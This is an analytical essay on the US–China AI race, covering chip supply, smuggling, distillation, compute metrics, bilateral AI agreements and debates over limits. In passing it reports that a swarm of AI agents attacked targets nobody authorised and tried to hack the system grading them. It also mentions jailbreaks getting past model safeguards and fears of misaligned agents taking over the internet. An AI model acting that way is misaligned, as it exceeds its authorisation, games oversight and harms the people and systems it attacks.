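Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips covers these companies' subsidiaries in any country, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But the companies could still rent time on chips that someone else owned, which McGuire called a significant loophole.

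Losing rented chips could greatly increase the lag if it slowed Chinese releases. If Moonshot released a model 64 days behind the frontier and no Chinese company released a better one for a year, the lag would grow to about 14 months.

Some chips reach China illegally. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips, assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. The discrepancy doesn't prove smuggling, and it covers only one route.

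### Why a sevenfold lead is worth only months

If computing power were all that mattered, a country with a seventh of the American supply would be about two years behind. Epoch AI finds that new capacity grows 2.5 times a year, and a supply growing at that rate takes about two years to increase sevenfold. The actual lag in models is much shorter, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

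Suppose that better methods quadruple what a chip can achieve each year, and that Chinese developers learn them as fast as American developers do. Useful computing power then grows tenfold a year (2.5 × 4), and a sevenfold lead in chips equals about ten months of growth. The fourfold improvement is an assumption, and methods don't spread instantly. But the calculation shows that a sevenfold lead in chips is compatible with an eight-month lead in models.

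A laggard can also train its models on the answers of better ones, which developers call distillation. This saves computing power because the stronger model has already done the heavy computation needed to find good answers. McGuire describes distillation as part of an aggressive Chinese campaign to steal American technology. According to 佘, American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all stepped up their efforts against it in the autumn of 2026. He considers the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite those efforts the clearest counterexample to the theory that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

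He is right about "entirely". But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses improved, so we can't tell from the release how much distillation helped. Moonshot credits its previous model, Kimi K3, to its own design advances, as one would expect.

The number of chips in China is also a poor measure of how many people can use Chinese models. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure helps these models spread. If American cloud companies run Moonshot's models, Moonshot doesn't need enough chips to serve every user itself.

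### What training compute no longer tells

For years, outsiders usually estimated a model's ability from its training compute, the number of operations used to train it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that this still works. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability.

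An H200 might manage roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, about 32,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in three months. The missing Malaysian servers alone could have held more than twice that many chips, though probably no single company had them all. A shortage of chips for the final training run therefore does not rule out a very capable Chinese model.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage where a model practices tasks and learns from its results. A reply points out that Kaplan said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. Measuring training compute has the same weakness that counting launchers had in the 1970s, when each launcher came to carry more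 warheads.

Kaplan's correction also affects older research. Epoch AI estimates how much of the gains came from more computing power and how much from better software by comparing models' abilities with estimates of their training compute. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models, they probably attributed too much of the gains to computing power and too little to software.

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it measures a result of training, regardless of how many operations the training used. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

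The American lead in chips still matters. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need chips to test ideas that may fail and to serve customers, and the compute used to train a finished model doesn't include either. Parrack argues that a lead in chips will matter more as AI takes over research, because extra chips can then run more AI researchers or experiments. If he is right, the widening gap in computing power could later widen the gap in models, though it hasn't clearly done so yet.

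He also considers the possibility that China pools its chips while the United States does not. If five American companies equally split nine times China's computing power, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

### What outsiders cannot see

American labs know much more about the American side of the comparison than anyone else does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside them. The company proposes to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining losses, but OpenAI measured its losses on private code, so nobody else can repeat the test on a Chinese model.

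Even outsiders with special access can publish only part of what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. If so, part of the American lead consists of methods that chip counts and public tests cannot measure.

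The largest unknown on the Chinese side is how many chips developers can use. Customs data can count a smuggled chip in the country it passed through and a rented chip in the country where it is located. Chips made and packaged in China may not appear in the data at all. The ratios of seven or nine to one therefore describe where chips are thought to be, and Chinese labs could have access to noticeably more computing power than those ratios suggest.

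## Does being behind stop China from accepting limits?

Being behind probably makes China unwilling to sign a limit that would hold it in second place. China has still reached five understandings on AI with the United States since 2024, but none of them restricts how capable either country's models may become. The evidence about such limits is indirect, because Washington has not publicly offered Beijing one.

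### The Geneva talks

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the talks, the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. McGuire, who worked for President Biden at the time, gives a slightly milder account, in which the Chinese diplomats complained about the controls.

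Sun Chenghao gives a Chinese account of the same meeting in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes that the discussions covered AI risks, global governance and issues of mutual concern, and he does not mention chips. The accounts are compatible if each delegation mostly talked about its own subject.

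Complaining about chip controls is almost the same as complaining about being behind, because Washington uses the controls to limit China's supply of computing power. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap. But the Geneva talks are weaker evidence than they appear for the claim that arms control requires rough parity. The Americans had come to discuss shared risks, and a discussion would not have committed China to anything.

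China has also broken off or refused talks for reasons unrelated to who was ahead. It ended climate discussions in 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it later declined nuclear talks over American arms sales to the island. So the refusal in Geneva may reflect how Beijing bargains more than which limits it would accept.

### Distrust of a stronger partner

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Chinese officials are wary of any deal that might slow China's development or lock it into second place. Countries that are behind usually object to a freeze for this reason, but Chinese officials are also wary because they remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the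 nineteenth century.

McGuire describes a similar attitude in the Chinese military. He writes that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They also think that the Soviet Union's concessions in arms control talks contributed to its decline. McGuire paraphrases them in an essay arguing that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, so he may have picked the most uncompromising views.

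If his paraphrase is fair, it is a problem for the idea that China will negotiate once it has caught up. The Soviet Union made some of its largest concessions, such as those in the INF Treaty, after it had reached parity, so strategists who consider such concessions a mistake have reason to refuse limits even after China reaches parity. *Before parity*, the China Books Review essay that expects serious talks once Beijing has comparable capabilities, draws almost the opposite lesson from the Cold War.

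Chinese scholars writing under their own names describe the problem as more mutual. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, says each country fears falling behind and so invests more. On military AI, Qi writes, neither is "willing or likely to make concessions on its own initiative". Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that produced the collection, agrees that "no major power wants to fall behind". Xiao asks Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance as a matter of containing China.

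Neither scholar names China's inferiority as the obstacle to accepting limits. This could be tact, since few people in Beijing would want to say in print that their country is losing. Or they may think the rivalry would be just as hard to restrain if the two countries were equal.

Qi also gives a reason why being behind could make China want limits. Better AI surveillance might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then fear that it had to use its weapons in a crisis or lose them. If Chinese leaders take this danger seriously, they would have good reason to want limits on what American AI can do, perhaps even if they had to accept limits on their own.

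### Reasons that have little to do with the gap

Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, or, as The Economist puts it, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, notes that Chinese strategy documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason across many fields. China focuses instead on spreading AI through industry and government, while the United States works on improving the best models.

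This difference could make some limits easier for China to accept and others harder. China might give up less than the United States under a limit on only the most advanced models. But a cap on total computing power, unlike a cap on Soviet missiles, would restrict something the whole economy uses, and China might refuse it even at parity.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in The Economist that it is hard to separate the data used to monitor AI safety from information that matters for AI development. Some people in China therefore suspect that American requests for safety data are a ruse to steal technology. Inspections of nuclear missile sites were more dangerous to the weaker side, but in AI the leader usually has more secrets worth stealing, so in theory a laggard should worry less about inspection.

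A third explanation, from McGuire, is that Chinese leaders have never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban only nine months after it. Ding similarly expects real progress on AI only after a tragic accident. But Johnson proposed his freeze fifteen months after the crisis, and Moscow rejected it. The crisis seems to have helped the two sides reach agreements that didn't affect the nuclear balance, but not the freeze, which would have locked that balance in.

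### What Beijing has asked for

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for international rules on AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. MIRI is an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), so it was looking for encouraging statements.

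In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned in Davos that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In Washington that September, he repeated that AI must develop under human control, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

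In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with a stronger warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* argues that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that runaway growth in machine intelligence could threaten human survival.

A few people on the Chinese side have talked about slowing AI development. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI development and even to slow it. The Economist also reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of a pause.

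In the statements that MIRI collected, none of the leaders offers to cap what Chinese developers may build. The concrete proposals would mostly help China or require little of it. Beijing wants an international AI body under the United Nations and wants Western countries to share AI technology with poorer ones. Sharing would weaken the American lead. Moscow's disarmament plans of the early 1960s were similarly favorable to the Soviet Union.

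An offer to pause AI development could mean two things. Both countries could stop where they are, which would keep China several months behind for as long as the pause lasted. Or they could agree not to go beyond the best existing American model, in which case the United States would have to stop at once while China could keep working until it caught up. If a Chinese diplomat proposes a pause without specifying which kind, the proposal doesn't show whether China would accept staying behind.

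### Do Chinese leaders mean it?

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, doesn't think being behind stops China from accepting limits. He told The Economist that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad". The documents that accompanied DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 lend him some support, because they left out safeguards that are common in American labs. The Economist suggests two innocent explanations for the omission, that Chinese models may not yet have been powerful enough to pose the gravest threats and that their developers lacked the time and money for testing.

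The first of those excuses is getting weaker. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the model's skill at hacking, and it cannot take them back. Yaqiu Wang (2026) explains in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese AI companies can operate only as long as the Communist Party allows it, and that Beijing acts quickly against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that make their users emotionally dependent. If so, the government could probably have stopped the release. Either it did not consider the model dangerous or it cared more about the benefits of spreading Chinese technology.

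However, Qiushi is aimed mainly at the Party's own officials, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to embarrass Americans. Yi Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Chinese censors remove opinions that conflict with the state's aims, but these warnings circulate, which suggests that the leadership at least tolerates them. Because of that censorship, though, agreement among Chinese experts may not reflect independent judgments.

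Wang also cautions that in Beijing "AI safety" includes ideological control and regime security. When Xi demands that AI stay under human control, he may partly mean the Party's control. That worry would be sincere, since a government that polices what chatbots say about Tiananmen would not welcome a system that nobody can govern. But it might lead to rules on content and registration rather than limits on how capable a model can be.

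Chinese commentators suspect the Americans of the same trick. The Economist reported that some of those discussing Anthropic's Mythos think American labs use safety concerns to control how the technology develops. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media said before the September summit that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. They expected further American restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

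Even if that confidence is misplaced, it would give China a reason to refuse a freeze. McGuire also believes that China thinks it can overcome the gap. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed China's few orders for Nvidia's H200 chips to its effort to build its own chip industry. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now in the hope of independence later. A government that had accepted second place would be more likely to buy the chips.

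We can't tell from China's speeches whether it sincerely wants limits on AI, because it has been behind for as long as it has been making them, and we don't know what it would say if it were ahead. I think Chinese leaders probably believe that advanced AI is dangerous and also prefer remedies that would slow the United States first. I would say the same of most governments in this position. A decision to hold back a strong Chinese model on safety grounds would be better evidence of sincerity than another speech.

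### What the two countries have agreed

| Date | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans, not AI, will control the use of nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| October 2025 | To work together on AI | What they would work on |
| May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | How cooperation would work |
| September 2026 | To establish the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count |
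| November 2026 | To keep humans involved in major military action, and to set "minimum guardrails" | How the rule would work, and what the guardrails are |

Xi and Biden reached the nuclear understanding six months after the Geneva talks. Sun writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so each country can still use AI to detect an attack or advise a commander. He recommends persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and extending it to other strategic weapons. McGuire was more doubtful, and expected nuclear weapons to be the only military field in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI.

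Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to open a dialogue between the two governments. According to Fudan University (2026), the summit gave AI a more pragmatic place in the US–China relationship.

The first session took place in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. The two sides held it under their existing trade consultation mechanism, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). McGuire had wanted any AI dialogue to exclude export controls. Excluding them is harder in a trade forum, which may be why the forum suited Beijing.

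The Washington summit produced the most precise wording. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the same commitments. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show the main difference, which is that the Americans write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

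Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts in the article thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

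In a speech before the next summit (Shenzhen, 19 November), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be useful, but it would not by itself commit either government to holding back a model that fails its tests.

At Shenzhen, China asked for rules on AI even though it was behind, and the United States resisted them. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two presidents nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails", though BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives no details of them. The next day, Trump told reporters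 that he and Xi would draw up safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI that same day. It goes beyond nuclear weapons, as Sun had recommended. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work, so it may only appear to contradict McGuire's forecast. A commander who approved a list of targets chosen by an AI system would seem to satisfy Bessent's description. Qi had already observed that both militaries are embedding AI at many points before anyone presses the button, so who presses it is not the hard problem.

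China's position has changed since Geneva, where it would not discuss safety while the chip controls remained. Washington relaxed them a little in January 2026. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, AsiaOne reports. Xi still accepted talks and a rule of conduct while the United States was trying to increase its lead. This fits the view that a country that is behind objects to agreements that would lock it into that position, rather than to all agreements.

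The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If their joint safety rules include a ceiling on models or chips, China will have to say for the first time what ratio between the two countries it would accept.

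## Would the United States accept limits while ahead, and should it widen its lead first?

While Donald Trump is president, the United States will probably not accept limits that would end its lead in AI. Some American analysts want to widen the lead first, hoping that a weaker China would bargain. But tighter export controls would probably take years to produce the lead they want. McGuire, who makes the fullest case for this plan, also doesn't explain what would make Washington keep a bargain once it was that far ahead.

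### The administration's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to talk to China about AI while staying ahead of it. In June 2026 he named China getting ahead as the biggest risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). His aims for the dialogue are modest by comparison. He said in November that it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

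These two goals are compatible as long as the talks don't limit American capabilities. So far they haven't, and even the understanding on military AI that Udinmwen describes sets no limits.

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He also told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In 1964 President Johnson offered a freeze that would have kept the American lead in missiles. Trump has not publicly offered China even a freeze of that kind, perhaps because he thinks one country can win the AI race.

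### Talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits. It gives two examples of such limits failing. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty and built warships without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons program.

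The naval example is weaker than it looks, because Japan gave two years' notice before withdrawing, and the treaty had already held its battleship fleet to three fifths of the American one for more than a decade. The biological example is more worrying, because laboratories are easy to hide and the convention provided for no routine inspections. R Street thinks AI has the same problem, since nobody can tell a compliant research program from one that breaks the rules. This is a good reason to reject unverifiable limits, but not to reject all limits.

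*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, is more hopeful about agreed rules. It suggests discussing what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. The United States already has principles for military AI that 54 other countries support, so it could promote them without giving up any capability. Washington could therefore accept the proposal easily, but doing so wouldn't show whether it would accept a real limit.

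### Rejecting arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can do legal work and help write fraudulent emails, and an inspector would see no difference. They also expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party ignores it in China. They would deny China what it needs to build AI, including chips, chipmaking machines, trained people and access to cloud computing.

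Dodge and Hochberg think China strongly favors AI arms control because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China rejected calls for slower development from the leaders of several American AI companies, and its foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". This doesn't fit Dodge and Hochberg's view well, because a government hoping to trick its rival into slowing down would have had good reason to welcome those calls.

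Their alternative also depends on tracking chips, which they think inspectors could not do well enough for a treaty. They cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. An embargo is easier to police in one respect, because American and allied companies can check buyers before a sale, while treaty inspectors would need access inside China. But Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section with this figure. If the estimates are right, the United States would eventually face a stronger China with no agreement in place.

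### Restraint until China catches up

*Before parity*, the China Books Review essay, predicts serious talks only once China has comparable capabilities, but it proposes that Washington set some rules before then. When a new model clearly passed the state of the art, a pause would give others time to repair their defenses. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models took the lead. The United States could also let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese companies.

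A leader that is unsure of staying ahead has some reason to accept such rules, because they would protect it if it fell behind. Accepting them would also involve little sacrifice, since a company could keep using its new model privately during the pause.

The essay cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Chinese and open-source developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months. The forecast was about right. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale in October, hacks about as well as a later version of Mythos from June. But no serious talks on limits followed, because the Americans had better models by then. If "comparable capabilities" means matching the newest American models, China might not have them for many years, if ever.

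### The plan to widen the gap

McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control in Trump's first term, wants the United States to widen its lead rather than wait for parity. He sees three ways to change China's mind. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that a stronger China cooperates, or it could wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing. He recommends the third option, "maximum pressure", which means closing the loopholes in the controls until China is much further behind.

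McGuire reasons that as long as China thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that would stop it from doing so. If it instead saw a wide and growing gap, and considered American AI a grave threat, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI. It would then keep its own promises because it would expect superior American models to expose any cheating. McGuire thinks tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He doesn't say how large a lead would persuade China to negotiate.

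Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months and says that engagement with China works best from a large advantage. It adds that a close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the policy. The paper also cites tests in which a common jailbreak was used to get around models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese safeguards were evidently weaker, but a wider gap would not obviously improve them, because a developer that is further behind may cut more corners to catch up.

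### Would a weaker China bargain?

In written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6 in January 2025. If so, the United States was already far ahead in 2024, when Chinese diplomats at the Geneva talks complained about American chip controls. That November, China agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons but accepted no limit on its models.

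This is only weak evidence against McGuire. Another estimate puts the gap before R1 at about ten months. His argument requires Chinese leaders to fear American AI, and they had less reason to in 2024, when models were much less threatening than Mythos.

The nuclear record is more discouraging. The Soviet Union responded to American superiority in 1964 by building missiles, and it agreed to talks only after most of the gap had closed.

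McGuire could reply that the United States had no way to stop the Soviet Union from building missiles but can stop China from getting chips. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that China cannot yet build and that the United States and its allies refuse to sell. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. So China could fall further behind even if it is as determined as the Soviet Union was.

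### How long would it take?

A rough calculation shows how quickly a complete cutoff could widen the gap. As in the earlier calculation, the United States starts with seven times China's computing power, and useful computing power grows tenfold a year (2.5 times from more chips and four times from better methods). China keeps its existing chips but can add only 2 percent as much computing power as the United States does, which is McGuire's figure for Chinese production. On these assumptions:

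lead in months = 12 × log₁₀(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

| Years after the cutoff | Ratio of American to Chinese computing power | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 |
| 3 | 36 | 19 |

Even with no smuggling and no rented chips, the lead would take about two and a half years to reach eighteen months. The formula probably overstates the lead, because it gives ten months today, while most tests show three to eight. But it assumes that Chinese developers learn American methods immediately. If American companies stopped distillation and kept their methods secret, the lead would grow faster.

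Partially tightening restrictions would achieve less. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which is equivalent to a lead of about a year under the formula.

Two and a half years may be too long to wait. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. If he is even roughly right, the most urgent reason for an agreement would arise well before the lead that is supposed to produce one.

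### A threat instead of a squeeze

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on pacing AI.

A threat gives China a reason to sign an agreement only if signing would stop Washington from carrying it out. McGuire wants to tighten chip controls whatever China does and keep them out of the talks, so China could gain limits on American AI by signing, but not more chips. A conditional threat would give China more to gain. But if Washington threatened to tighten chip controls unless China signed, it would have to be willing to leave them as they are if China did, and McGuire's central argument is that it shouldn't.

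### What would hold Washington to the bargain?

McGuire explains why a weak China would keep its promises, but not why a strong America would. In his plan, American models detect Chinese cheating and Washington punishes it. China would have weaker models for detecting American cheating and, as he says himself, little leverage.

In the earlier freeze illustration, racing reduces each side's strength by 10 points. If China, the laggard, now has 20 points, both countries accept a freeze only if they expect China to end a race with between 10 and 30. Maximum pressure is meant to make China expect fewer than 30 points, but if both countries come to expect fewer than 10, the United States no longer wants the freeze.

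American behavior in the Cold War supports the same conclusion, since Nixon gave up nuclear superiority only when he could not restore it, and he kept the American lead in MIRVs. The Washington Naval Treaty is a better precedent for McGuire's argument, because the United States gave up a shipbuilding race that it would probably have won. But Congress didn't want to pay for that race, whereas AI companies are paying for much of the AI race themselves.

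Beijing has reason to doubt that American restraint would last. A treaty approved by the Senate, or inspectors inside American laboratories, would reduce that doubt. But a president could still withdraw from a treaty, and the larger the American lead, the less China could do in response.

### Would a large lead invite sabotage?

Fear of American AI might make China negotiate, as McGuire hopes, but it might also make China attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that if one country came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage its AI projects, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centers. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction,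 and thought it could deter either side from trying to dominate.

The China Books Review essay also says that China's incentive for sabotage grows as it sees itself falling further behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks advocates of an overwhelming American advantage how China would react. McGuire's essay doesn't discuss sabotage, although his plan relies on China feeling threatened.

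Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, criticized the theory in 2025, arguing that countries cannot observe one another's AI progress well enough to know when to act. They might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Satellites cannot detect a better training method the way they can detect a missile silo under construction. Bombing a data center in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could also start the war the attacker wanted to avoid.

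A wider gap would change China's options as well as its motives. Better American defenses would make quiet sabotage by Chinese hackers harder, but China's missiles would still work. That might deter China altogether, or leave it with only the most dangerous kinds of attack. Nobody knows which, so a plan that depends on frightening a nuclear power should account for the second possibility.

### When a lead is less worth defending

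A leading country has more reason to accept limits if its own systems endanger it. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

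The American lead is too small to survive a long slowdown for safety work. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would gain one extra year for that work, but China would gain twelve months on them if it kept its pace. A lead of three to eight months would be gone well before the two years ended, while a lead of eighteen months would survive. This is probably a better argument for a wide lead than McGuire's, because it doesn't depend on China agreeing to anything. The United States would lose less of its lead if Chinese progress relies heavily on American ideas, since China would then slow down too.

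Amodei wants to coordinate with China without sacrificing the US lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable and wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

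*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, cites Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. This is unfair to Amodei's safety concerns, which also apply to his own company. But to Beijing, a slowdown that leaves the United States ahead and the chip controls in place looks much like Johnson's freeze.

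A lead is also worth less if it doesn't last. Moonshot needed about half a year to match Mythos at hacking, and anyone can now download Moonshot's model. If the United States can expect only a few months of advantage from each new model, it gives up less by agreeing to hold one back. But some Americans conclude instead that the United States must develop AI faster.

Domestic pressure for a slowdown grew in the autumn of 2026. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed his company's work and said competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

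Some Americans asked for China to be part of the slowdown. On 10 September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two governments to explore this at their September AI dialogue. Later that month, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek an AI agreement with Xi Jinping. In their letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for standards for testing AI and technical means of verifying them. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

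None of this has persuaded the president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination between companies and write their standards into law before it could extend the approach abroad. He doubts that Congress will act in time. His colleague Singer thinks China's position may change once its companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. American companies have already seen such behavior in theirs, which persuaded several of them to ask for a slowdown, but the government does not want one.

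## Could chips, energy, manufacturing and talent offset one another?

Chips, energy, manufacturing and talent can offset one another only in part. Plentiful electricity lets China get by with less efficient chips, but it can't replace chips that China doesn't have. China's hold over rare earths has been more useful, because in 2025 it helped persuade Washington to relax some controls on chip technology. But those deals did not limit what either country could build.

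### Who has more of what

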